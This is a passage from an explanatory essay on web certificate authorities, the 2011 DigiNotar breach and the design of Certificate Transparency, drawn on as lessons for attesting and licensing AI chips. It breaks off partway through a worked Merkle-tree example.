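# Web certificate authority failures and transparency logs as lessons for verifying AI chips

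## Web certificates, chip attestations and the parties that vouch for them

A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Organizations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign these statements, which browsers rely on to tell a bank's real site from an impostor. The system is about thirty years old and has had publicly documented failures, including the 2011 break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar. It also has a working remedy called Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that let outsiders see which certificates the authorities have signed.

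The web's record with certificates now bears on AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models. A government that wants to control who uses these chips, or for what, cannot station an inspector in every data center. Several proposals would therefore have the chips report on themselves, or run only while they hold a signed permission. Either way, someone far from the hardware relies on a signature without seeing the facts behind it, as a browser does when it accepts a website's certificate. Some of the chip technology is already on sale and some has only been proposed, and in places the comparison with the web is only an analogy.

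### Keys, hashes and signatures

A key pair is two numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody knows a practical way to compute a private key of adequate length from the public key.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same hash. Someone who keeps the hash can therefore check years later whether a copy of the file is identical to the original.

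To create a digital signature, the signer hashes a message and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm only that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature can be valid even if the message is false, and if a thief copies the private key, nobody can distinguish the thief's signatures from the owner's.

### One connection, step by step

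A public key received over a network carries no proof of who owns it, so the web uses certificates, in which an issuer vouches for the key's owner. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out their format. Each certificate contains the owner's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number, the dates when its validity starts and ends, and the issuer's signature over all of this information.

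When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate. The certificate is public and anyone could have copied it, so the server also signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address bar and that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period. Chrome also checks that the key is long enough and that the certificate permits this kind of use, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

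To check the issuer's signature, the browser needs the issuer's public key. The server sends this key in another certificate, called an intermediate, in which a higher authority vouches for it. The chain ends at a root certificate, which an authority has signed with its own key. Anyone can make such a self-signature, so it proves nothing. The browser accepts the root because it already holds a copy in its root store, the list of authorities that a browser or operating system accepts. Cooper and colleagues explain that the chain is needed because software starts out with only a limited number of authority keys that it can be sure of, so every other key has to lead back to one of those. Intermediates also let authorities keep the root's private key offline and do the daily signing with a key that is easier to replace.

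Much therefore depends on the root store, and a handful of companies and foundations decide what goes into it. Google adds and removes roots in Chrome at its own discretion, under a published policy, and the Chrome Root Program says that a changed list typically reaches running browsers within 24 hours of its release. Mozilla keeps the list for Firefox, and Apple and Microsoft keep their own. The lists differ substantially. *Certificate Root Stores*, by Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, reports that in 2022 Microsoft's list held 432 root certificates, Apple's 159 and Mozilla's 158, and that 247 of Microsoft's appeared in neither of the other two. curl's *CA certificates extracted from Mozilla*, a copy of Mozilla's list for use in other software, held 144 certificates on December 2, 2025. The number of organizations is smaller, because one organization often owns several certificates. The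 heaviest penalty a browser maker can impose on an authority is distrust, which means that its root store stops accepting some or all of the authority's certificates.

The browser still has to check whether the authority has revoked the certificate since signing it. Under the limit Chrome enforced in 2025, a website's certificate could be valid for up to 398 days, and its private key can leak early in that period. The authority then revokes the certificate, and every browser has to be notified.

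The older method is a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The authority publishes it regularly, and software downloads it. Any server can pass the list on, because the signature reveals any tampering. However, Cooper and colleagues note that a revocation may not reach users until the next scheduled list, which can take an hour, a day or a week.

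The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a live query. The browser asks about one certificate and gets back a signed "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, define "good" to mean, at a minimum, that no current certificate with that serial number is revoked, which doesn't establish that the authority ever issued one. An intruder who signs a certificate without the authority's knowledge can therefore get a "good" for it. The standard allows, but does not require, an authority to answer "revoked" for serial numbers it has no record of issuing. Neither lists nor live queries help until the issuer or somebody else notices that something is wrong.

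A more mundane weakness of OCSP is that its error messages are unsigned. An attacker between browser and bank can forge a "try later" reply or drop the query, and the check gives no protection if the browser carries on without an answer. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, judged that the protocol as it then stood was making nobody more secure. By then, authorities had begun to abandon it. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made the service optional in August 2023. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, described this change when it announced plans to drop its own OCSP service.

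Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly for privacy reasons. Each query revealed to the authority which website someone at a given network address was about to visit. At its peak, the service received about 340 billion queries a month, according to Aas (2025), *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Firefox has gone back to revocation lists, in compressed form. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes about 3,000 active lists that total 300 MB, far too much to download daily. Firefox instead downloads an encoding of the same revocations that averages 300 kB a day, updates it every 12 hours and checks certificates on the user's own machine. Chrome users receive a hand-picked set, which covered about 1% of all revocations by Mozilla's count.

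### Any authority can vouch for any site

The browser checks only whether the chain ends in the root store, not whether the bank chose the authority that signed the certificate.

Cooper and colleagues describe a 1993 scheme for secure email in which an authority could certify only names that fell under its own name. For example, a company's authority could certify that company's staff. The later certificate format dropped this rule. An authority's certificate may contain "name constraints" that limit the authority to certain domains, but the standard does not require them, and most authorities on the public web have none. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) counts this "unconstrained and global certification authority" among the biggest challenges in web security.

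A bank can buy its certificate from a careful authority, with guarded vaults and two-person rules, and still be impersonated. An attacker can break into a careless authority and have it sign a certificate that pairs the bank's name with the attacker's key. This is misissuance, the signing of something the rules did not permit. The attacker then intercepts customers' connections to the bank and presents the false certificate. The browser shows the page as secure because the name matches, the dates are valid and the chain ends at an accepted root. Neither the bank nor its own authority has made a mistake, and before public logs existed, the bank had no dependable way to find out about the false certificate.

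If a browser accepts n authorities, and each has an independent chance p of serious misissuance in a given year, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With fifty authorities at an illustrative 1% each, that is about 40%. If forty-nine were flawless and one had a 10% chance, users of every website would still face the full 10%, whichever authority their own sites used. Attackers look for the weakest authority, so every site is only as secure as that authority's defenses. Each unconstrained intermediate adds another key that can issue certificates for any website.

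Two partial defenses exist. Root stores can restrict an authority to certain domains, as Firefox does with several. However, the curl project warns that its exported copy of Mozilla's list loses those limits, so software that uses the copy accepts the same authorities for every domain. A domain owner can also publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, an entry in the internet's address system that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for that domain. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) argues that flaws in both the concept and its operation undermine the protection. The design itself limits the protection because the authority checks the record before signing, but the browser never does. An honest authority will reject a fraudulent request, but an intruder who controls a hacked authority can skip the check.

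### Reports and permissions for chips

In remote attestation, a device signs a report of its identity and software, and someone elsewhere checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms, which apply to AI chips with little adjustment.

When the device starts, code that the maker has fixed permanently in the hardware measures the next piece of software, typically by hashing it, before letting it run. That piece then measures the one after it, and so on. When a check is due, the verifier can send a fresh random number, which prevents the device from replaying an old report. The device puts the hashes and the number into a report and signs it with a private key held in its hardware. The maker has already certified the matching public key, much as a CA certifies a website's.

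The chip verifier checks this evidence by confirming the signature and the maker's certificate and comparing the hashes with a list of known-good values. It then issues its own signed result. The relying party is whoever acts on that result, which might be a regulator or a customer who rents the chip and wants to know that nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA's data-center chips already support such checks. NVIDIA itself certifies the keys, answers the revocation queries and publishes the known-good values, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

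Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the "passport" model, the device obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to the relying party, as a website shows its certificate. In the "background-check" model, the device sends raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. This resembles an OCSP query and would have the same side effect of letting the verifier learn who is dealing with whom.

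On either route, the relying party has to hold the verifier's public key, and the verifier has to hold the maker's. These stored keys serve as a root store. Unlike a browser, a verifier can also limit its exposure by storing the keys of individual chips instead of the maker's key, so that it would reject a false certificate from the maker for any other chip. This is feasible for a known stock of chips in known buildings but becomes laborious as the number of chips grows. The relying party still depends on the verifier's honesty and competence. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, observes that hardware attestation shifts the need for trust to the maker and the verifier but does not remove it.

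An offline license is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid license, an AI chip runs more slowly or not at all. The chip checks the signature against a built-in public key, so it needs no network connection for this check. Its owner must obtain a new license before the old one expires.

Licensing reverses the direction of the check, because the chip is the relying party and acts on the issuer's signature. If chips accepted licenses from any of several issuers, they would share the web's weakest-authority problem, since one careless issuer could unlock them all. Using a single issuer would avoid that problem but leave no alternative if the issuer lost its key.

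The table sets the web's roles beside their possible counterparts.

| Web role | In chip attestation | In offline licensing | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority, which signs the statement | The maker, which certifies the chip's key, and the chip verifier, which signs the result | The license issuer | Close, though attestation splits the job between parties |
| Website owner, who holds the certified key and suffers from a false certificate | The chip holds the key; its owner operates it | The chip's owner, who receives the license | No clear counterpart: the chip's owner may profit from a false result or license and has little reason to report it |
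| Browser, which relies on the statement | A regulator or a customer | The chip itself | Close |
| Root store, whose keeper chooses among many authorities and can drop one | The keys that the verifier and the relying party store | The issuer's key inside the chip | No clear counterpart: the keys have an equivalent, but no independent keeper stands ready to replace a failed maker or issuer |

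## The DigiNotar compromise of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services under the PKIoverheid scheme. Browsers and operating systems worldwide trusted its root certificate, so they would accept a certificate it issued for any website. In the summer of 2011, an intruder signed hundreds of false certificates on DigiNotar's servers. An attacker used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

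Most of the public evidence comes from Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar hired on August 30, 2011. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, by Fox-IT's chief executive (Prins, 2011), gave preliminary findings within a week, before anyone had analyzed the firewall logs. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later, using about 400 disk images from 265 systems. The two reports differ in places. Unless the text names another source, the dates and figures below come from the later report because it is based on more evidence.

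### From a web server to the signing keys

The intruder got in on June 17 through two public web servers that ran outdated software with known security holes, then moved into the office network and reached the certificate-signing servers on July 1. Those servers were in a locked room behind double doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. Outsiders could not reach them directly from the internet, so the intruder relayed connections through DigiNotar machines that were already compromised. Prins adds that all the signing servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username and password gave access to all of them, and that the password was weak enough to crack by brute force.

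DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures without releasing the key. Once an employee activated a key with a smart card and PIN, the device signed whatever the authority's software sent it. Several of DigiNotar's certificate authorities were publishing signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active all the time. Administrator rights on a server connected to the device were therefore enough for the intruder to use those keys without stealing them. DigiNotar also required two people to approve each customer's request, but they did so in office software before the request reached the signing servers, so an intruder on those servers could skip that step.

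The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on July 2 and first succeeded on July 10. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 rogue certificates with 53 different names. They included 26 for all of Google's subdomains, 25 for the CIA's website and 22 for Skype's subdomains, along with others for Facebook, Twitter, Mozilla's add-on site and the Tor anonymity network. Another 187 carried the names of other authorities' roots, although none of the copies that Fox-IT recovered could have signed further certificates. The known rogue certificates came from two servers, but the intruder had compromised all eight that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities.

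DigiNotar discovered the fraud on July 19 through an automated daily test that compared the certificates issued with the company's office records. The test had been out of order, and it found a mismatch when staff got it running again. According to Prins, DigiNotar immediately revoked 128 certificates, then another 129 on July 21 and 75 more on July 27. The intruder was still active and signed 124 certificates on July 20. DigiNotar brought in an outside security firm on July 25, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the break-in.

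One of the intruder's scripts contained a Persian phrase that Prins translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Investigators had found the same phrase after a March 2011 break-in at another authority, Comodo, that also produced rogue certificates. Certificate authorities therefore had several months' warning that someone was attacking them to obtain certificates. Fox-IT traced several of the intruder's connections to Iran and gave the addresses to the Dutch police, but its public report does not identify anyone.

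### The interception of Google traffic

The certificate used in the attack covered every subdomain of google.com. The intruder signed it on July 10, and large-scale use began on August 4. When people in Iran tried to reach Google, an attacker redirected them to a server that presented this certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did so by feeding false entries to the name servers that translate website names into network addresses. The attacker could have stolen the password, login cookie and mailbox contents of anyone who logged in. A stolen mailbox also gives access to other accounts, since services such as Facebook and Twitter send password resets by email.

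Investigators could estimate the scale because many browsers sent DigiNotar's server an OCSP query about the certificate. The server logged 654,313 such queries from 298,140 IP addresses. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent a query.

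In the final report, about 95% of the queries came from Iran. The interim report had put the Iranian share of addresses at over 99%. Most of the foreign addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to Tor, proxies or virtual private networks, which people inside Iran could have been using, so both reports support the conclusion that the attack was aimed at Iranian users. The reports also differ on when DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate. The interim report mentions the revocation of a google.com certificate on July 29, and elsewhere gives August 29 for the one used in the attack. The final report gives only August 29, which fits the server log, where "good" answers continue until 19:09 that evening.

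### Records that could not settle the damage

Once the attack was public, DigiNotar's customers needed to know which of its certificates were false. The company's records could not tell them.

The signing software wrote its logs to servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found more rogue certificates in the logs than in the certificate database, so somebody had deleted database records, and anyone able to do that could also have edited the logs. Suspicious entries might still lead investigators to rogue certificates, but their absence was not evidence that everything the server had signed was legitimate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how an intruder could have left no trace by backing up the database and logs, signing certificates and then restoring the backup.

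This uncertainty mattered most for the server that issued government and qualified certificates. Prins reported that its logs appeared intact, with no sign of deletions and no proof of a rogue certificate. But the intruder had held administrator rights there, and the server contained two serial numbers that matched no known certificate, so Fox-IT could not rule out misuse. It cleared only one of DigiNotar's authorities, which served card payments in shops, because that authority's smart card had reportedly stayed in a vault for the whole period. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed the other cards.

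The rogue Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's certificate database, and its serial number survived only in a leftover file on a signing server. DigiNotar spent July revoking the rogue certificates it could find, but it missed this one and learned of it because a victim posted it online. The signing log would not have helped much, since it recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number, which an authority needs to revoke it. The table lists what Fox-IT could recover from each kind of record.

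| Record | What it contained | Its limits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the signing software | 531 entries with suspicious names | Stored on the compromised servers, without serial numbers |
| Certificate database | 332 of those 531 certificates | Somebody had deleted entries |
| Files of serial numbers | 236 numbers with no obvious match to a log entry or certificate | No names, and some numbers may stem from software errors |
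| Log of the signing hardware | Nothing usable | The device kept it only briefly and lost it at every shutdown |
| Log of the OCSP server | Queries about nine serial numbers that matched nothing in the records | Covers only certificates that somebody's software checked |

The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum. Fox-IT also identified the rogue certificates by their conspicuous names, so a false certificate for an obscure Dutch company could have gone unnoticed. Certificates from before the break-in were also in doubt, because the software may have been able to copy an old certificate with the same serial number and dates but with the intruder's key.

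DigiNotar's OCSP server failed differently, by answering "good" for serial numbers it had no record of. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe this as the standard behavior at the time. The server therefore answered "good" to every browser that asked about the false Google certificate.

On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set the server to return "revoked" instead of "good" for any serial number missing from the office records, so nobody had to find a rogue certificate before blocking it. However, a forged copy with a genuine serial number would still have received a "good" response. An attacker could also still have blocked the queries, though there had been no reason to do so in August, when the server was returning "good".

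From August 4, the same server also received an average of about 25,000 queries a day about a certificate that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. Routinely comparing these queries with the list of issued certificates could have revealed the interception on its first day. Fox-IT set up this kind of monitoring when it arrived and later recommended it to other authorities. It also advised them to keep their logs on a separate machine, behind a gateway that lets data through in one direction only. An issuer of chip licenses would need the same separation, because an intruder who could both sign licenses and edit the only list of them could hide any number of forged ones.

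### How Chrome exposed the false certificate

On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site with a certificate warning. (The government's first letter on the affair to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, dates the post to August 27.)

The certificate had passed all the ordinary checks, including the query to the issuer's server. But Chrome also checked certificates for Google's sites against a list of accepted public keys that Google had built into the browser, a technique called key pinning. None of the listed keys appeared in the chain that the attacker presented, so Chrome rejected it even though DigiNotar was in the root store. The list came with the browser, so an attacker on the network could not alter it.

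Pinning worked because one company made the browser and ran the website. Most website owners had no way to get their keys into a browser's code. DigiNotar's server had also returned "good" for 545 queries about eight other serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues say the queries may have come from tests or smaller attacks. If they were attacks, no browser is known to have raised an alarm.

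The method also relied on users reporting the problem. Large-scale interception had gone on for 24 days before the forum post, and according to the final report, Google detected the attack only through Chrome users' reports. People using other browsers would have seen an ordinary secure page. Public certificate logs were later designed to let every website owner find fraudulent certificates.

### Silence, audits and supervision

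DigiNotar told neither the public nor the government about the break-in it had found in July. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), an inquiry by the Dutch government's audit service, notes that certificate authorities in the PKIoverheid scheme were contractually required to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the scheme. The government got its first indication of the break-in on August 29, when the German computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart (Computable, 2011). The same article says that DigiNotar noticed an attempted break-in as early as June 19, but Fox-IT's reconstruction gives the date as July 19 and contains nothing to support the earlier one.

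DigiNotar's delay in warning the public did harm. On July 28, a week before the mass interception began, the company found that somebody in Iran had been checking one of the rogue certificates. A warning then would have given browser makers several days to act. They could not have blocked the Google certificate by its serial number, which DigiNotar had not identified, so they would have had to stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates in general. Disclosure therefore threatened DigiNotar's whole business, which gave it a strong motive to keep quiet.

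DigiNotar insisted as late as August 30 that the government's certificates were safe, according to *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011). The next day a government official said there was no doubt about the security of DigiD, the login service for Dutch citizens, because the state's certificates followed a separate route. A member of the Tweede Kamer quoted that statement in a debate a few weeks later. Officials had assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems for government certificates apart from its other certificate systems, but both were in the same Windows domain.

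DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that its management system complied with the European standards for certificate authorities of its kind. The latest audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Logica Business Consulting's *Rapport Evaluatie PKI*, an evaluation for the government, found that under the audit scheme, auditors could, without examining a company's computers, confirm that it had assigned security responsibilities and set security procedures. But people who relied on the certificates took the audit to mean that the systems were secure.

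Logica Business Consulting found other weaknesses in the scheme. The authority chose its own auditor. A major shortcoming counted as minor once the auditor approved a plan to fix it, so the authority could keep its certification in the meantime. Audit reports listed only shortcomings, so after an incident nobody could tell from them whether the auditor had looked at the part that failed.

Officials still relied heavily on these audits. Dirkx found that supervisors paid little attention to how deeply an auditor had looked, and that audits were never unannounced. The telecommunications regulator, OPTA, normally asked for the audit report around August each year and had not yet requested the one from March when the crisis began. Responsibility was also divided between OPTA, which supervised qualified certificates, and Logius, which supervised PKIoverheid. Neither supervised ordinary website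 certificates, such as the false Google certificate. Browser makers effectively supervised those.

OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on September 14. DigiNotar's bankruptcy receiver objected that no audit had ever criticized the single Windows domain or the lack of central logging. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) rejected the argument because an auditor's failure to criticize a measure does not prove that the measure meets the standard. OPTA added that DigiNotar's systems would have fallen short of the legal requirements even without the break-in. The Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), a district court, upheld the decision. OPTA's position was legally sound but awkward, because the same shortcomings had existed while DigiNotar was on its register.

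The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* (June 2012) examined how public bodies protect their digital communication with citizens. According to Computable's summary, the Board found senior officials far too remote from digital security to direct it. The Board also wanted OPTA and Logius to check whether certificate authorities were following the rules, and it called for a change in the culture of incident reporting. The minister's reply, the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012), describes the changes made by then. OPTA had more staff and visited every authority at least once a year. Annual penetration tests had become compulsory for PKIoverheid suppliers, and Logius planned to commission them itself, so the authorities would no longer choose their own testers. The government was also preparing a legal duty to report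 incidents.

### Distrust and its cost

Google and other major browser makers began rejecting DigiNotar's certificates within days of the forum post, as *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* reported. On August 31 Google also made Chrome block the rogue serial numbers known at the time, which by itself did not block certificates with unknown ones. On September 2 Fox-IT's preliminary work showed that the intruder had also breached the server for government and qualified certificates. The next day the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. Rejecting all of DigiNotar's certificates was the only safe course because nobody could separate the false ones from the genuine ones.

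That decision affected customers who had done nothing wrong. DigiNotar's certificates supported vehicle registration, the land registry and the citizens' login service. The government told the Tweede Kamer that distrust by Mozilla and Microsoft could disrupt many important processes, or even bring them to a standstill, at very short notice. Dirkx reports that officials did not know how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or what it used them for. The government took over DigiNotar's certificate operations on September 3. The company's customer lists proved important because they showed whom to warn.

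The government also persuaded Microsoft to delay the update that removed DigiNotar by a week, for the Netherlands only. Some organizations then blocked the update manually to get more time, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. Their computers therefore went on accepting DigiNotar's certificates, even though its signature no longer proved that a certificate was genuine. The bar association had gone back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper, according to the same letter.

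Professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their members' qualified certificates valid until replacements arrived. They lost on September 27, and all qualified and government certificates were revoked the next day. Most of the remaining public certificates were revoked on November 1. The tax administration kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra safeguards, and accepted the remaining risk.

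DigiNotar's customers could move to other authorities, and the company was small enough for browser makers to drop within days, which they could not do later with the much larger Symantec. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on September 19, and a court in Haarlem granted the petition the next day, 23 days after the forum post. Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011) noted that most browsers and operating systems had by then removed the company from their lists of trusted authorities.

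The American company VASCO had bought DigiNotar only in January 2011. VASCO sued the seller, and an Amsterdam court ordered the seller to repay the full purchase price of €3.7 million, according to the legal news site Advocatie. The court found that DigiNotar had not been secured as the sale contract guaranteed. According to Computable, the court also found that security experts had pointed out shortcomings to the seller in 2009.

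## The design of Certificate Transparency, 2011 to 2013

On November 22, 2011, nine weeks after a Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt, Google engineers Laurie and Langley (2011) published *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*. They wanted to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Every certificate would appear in public logs, and browsers would reject any certificate without proof of publication. Domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

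The next year, Laurie, Langley and Kasper turned the plan into a draft, *Certificate Transparency* (2012), for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. The finished text (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) has the same title, but engineers usually refer to it by its number, RFC 6962. The IETF gave the protocol experimental status and has since replaced it with a newer version.

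Google designed Certificate Transparency on the assumption that break-ins would continue. Laurie's 2014 magazine article *Certificate Transparency*, which shares its title with the specification, lists false or unauthorized certificates from Comodo, the Turkish authority TürkTrust and an intermediate under the French agency ANSSI. Authorities deserved some of the blame, but nobody knew how to build a system safe from every attack, so Google looked for a way to detect misissuance wherever it happened.

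### Why the rival remedies fell short

Laurie lists the conditions a remedy had to meet before Chrome could adopt it. It could not depend on every website changing on the same day, and it had to be open to small sites as well as large ones. It could not noticeably slow page loading, which ruled out consulting a second server before showing the page. It also should not add third parties that everyone had to trust, or ask users to judge certificates themselves.

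Google already had key pinning, which later exposed the DigiNotar certificate. *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Langley's blog ImperialViolet, announced that Chrome 13 would accept a certificate for most Google sites only if its chain contained a key from a short list of those belonging to Verisign, Google Internet Authority, Equifax and GeoTrust. Langley invited the operators of other large, high-security sites to ask to be included, but a browser maker could not maintain such lists by hand for the whole web. Evans (2013) proposed in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* that each site send its own list to browsers, which would enforce it on later visits.

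That solved the problem of scale but made accidents more serious. A site that loses its key cannot just announce a new one, because an attacker could do the same. Visitors whose browsers remember the old key are locked out until the pin expires. Laurie points out that a short expiry time gives little protection and a long one can mean a long outage. The messaging service Cryptocat had such an accident in Chrome when its certificate authority switched to a different intermediate certificate at renewal. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015) reports that the service was waiting for the release of Chrome 41 to recover.

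Another group of proposals compared certificates received at several places on the network. *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) describes a system of servers, called notaries, that regularly connect to websites and record the keys they receive. When a user's software receives an unfamiliar key, it checks the records of several notaries and accepts the key only if enough of them have recorded it for long enough. Stricter thresholds stop more attacks but also block more genuine sites, especially new ones and those that have recently changed keys.

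*Convergence* (Willis, 2011) describes a successor to Perspectives whose creator argued that it could replace certificate authorities entirely, with changes only to browsers. Notaries outside Iran would have seen Google's real key in August 2011, so they could have exposed the DigiNotar certificate. But the attacker controlled the victims' connections and could have blocked their queries to the notaries. Browsers would then have had to refuse the connection or continue without the check, as when an OCSP query fails.

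Langley turned down requests to add Convergence to Chrome. According to ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011), 99.99% of Chrome's users would never change the default notaries, and Chrome would stop working if those notaries failed. Google would therefore end up running them and learning which sites people visited. Notaries also cannot reach sites on a company's internal network, and users cannot reach notaries while they are stuck at the login page of a hotel or airport network (a captive portal). Laurie adds that a notary may not have seen a certificate only because the site has just renewed it.

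A third idea, standardized as DANE, was for domain owners to list their site's correct key or certificate in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DNSSEC, a system of signatures on DNS records, protects the entry from tampering. A browser could then reject a DigiNotar certificate for Google if Google's entry listed a different one. However, an attacker who controls the connection can block the lookup, and Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains that the only safe response to a failed lookup is to refuse the connection.

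Too many DNS lookups fail for innocent reasons. When Google had Chrome request an unusual type of DNS record that it knew existed, 4–5% of users could not retrieve it, according to ImperialViolet. A strict check would have cut those users off. DNSSEC also relied on 1024-bit RSA keys, which browser makers were trying to eliminate from the web because they were too short. Laurie objected that DANE would shift trust to the companies that register domain names, whose security record was worse than that of the certificate authorities. Those companies could also show a victim one set of records and everyone else another.

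The proposal most similar to Certificate Transparency was Sovereign Keys, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Boing Boing's *What do we do about untrustworthy Certificate Authorities?* (2012) notes that both use trees of hashes to build logs that people can check without trusting the operator. Laurie and Langley acknowledged the influence of Sovereign Keys.

### Fitting the design to existing websites

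In *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Langley derived requirements for a new scheme from the failures of earlier ones. Firewalls and captive portals block so much traffic that a browser can count on reaching only the site it is visiting, so that site's server has to deliver everything the browser needs to check its certificate. The scheme must also eventually be mandatory for every site, because few operators adopt optional protections. To make that acceptable, certificate authorities would do the extra work for most of their customers.

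In some early versions, a log's signature on a certificate expired quickly, so the log could cut off a false certificate by no longer signing it. This would also have solved the revocation problem. According to ImperialViolet, the designers reluctantly dropped the idea because website operators would have had to install new signatures almost daily. Offline licenses for AI chips would use the same idea, since a chip's permission lapses unless the issuer renews it.

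The designers also decided that neither browsers nor logs should judge which certificates are genuine. A site with several servers often has several valid certificates at once, so an unfamiliar certificate is weak evidence of an attack. Only the site's owner knows which certificates are genuine, and the owner needs a complete list of existing certificates to check. No such list was available before 2011.

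### Earlier records that expose tampering

A list of certificates is little help if its keeper can change it undetected, as the intruder at DigiNotar could change the company's database. By 2011, cryptographers had worked on this problem for two decades. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out to design a service that could certify when a document existed but could not falsify the date.

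In their scheme, a client sends the hash of a document, and the service returns a signed certificate with a serial number and the time. The certificate also includes details of the previous request and a hash that links it to the requests before that. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence whose later certificates other clients already hold. That would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which isn't feasible. A skeptic can check the sequence by asking the next client for its certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The only way left to cheat is to fake a chain of certificates longer than the skeptic is willing to check.

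Following a long chain is slow. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of public keys. With N documents in the tree, checking one takes about log₂ N steps instead of up to N. They suggested printing the top hash in a newspaper every day, since libraries would keep copies that nobody could alter unnoticed.

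A tree of this kind protects a fixed set of documents, but a log gets a new top hash as it grows. An operator could change an old entry, then build and sign a new tree that would look valid by itself. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* described a log whose operator must be able to prove, with little data, that an entry is present and that a newer version contains everything in an older one. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype proved that an entry was present with about 3 KB of data, where a simple hash chain might need 800 MB.

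Crosby and Wallach also stress that this works only if somebody asks for the proofs. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a particular version can tamper with it without being caught. Their security model therefore assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. Laurie and colleagues adopted the same tree for certificates, with a small change for logs whose size is not a power of two.

### A log with eight entries

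The tree below holds eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7. Each number or range stands for one hash.

```
                      0–7  (root)
                 /                \
            0–3                      4–7
          /     \                  /     \
       0–1       2–3            4–5       6–7
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     0     1   2     3        4     5   6     7
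```

The hashes in the bottom row come from the certificates themselves, and each hash above comes from the two below it. RFC 6962 uses the hash function SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes long. With ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the rules are:

- hash of an entry = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The first byte differs so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry, or the reverse. Changing any certificate changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The root therefore fixes the content and order of all eight entries.

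Suppose a browser maker wants to confirm that certificate 2 is in the log and has a copy of the certificate and the signed root. The log supplies three hashes, namely entry 3, the pair 0–1 and the group 4–7. The calculation then runs up the tree:

1. Hash certificate 2 to get the hash of entry 2.
2. Combine it with the hash of entry 3 to get 2–3.
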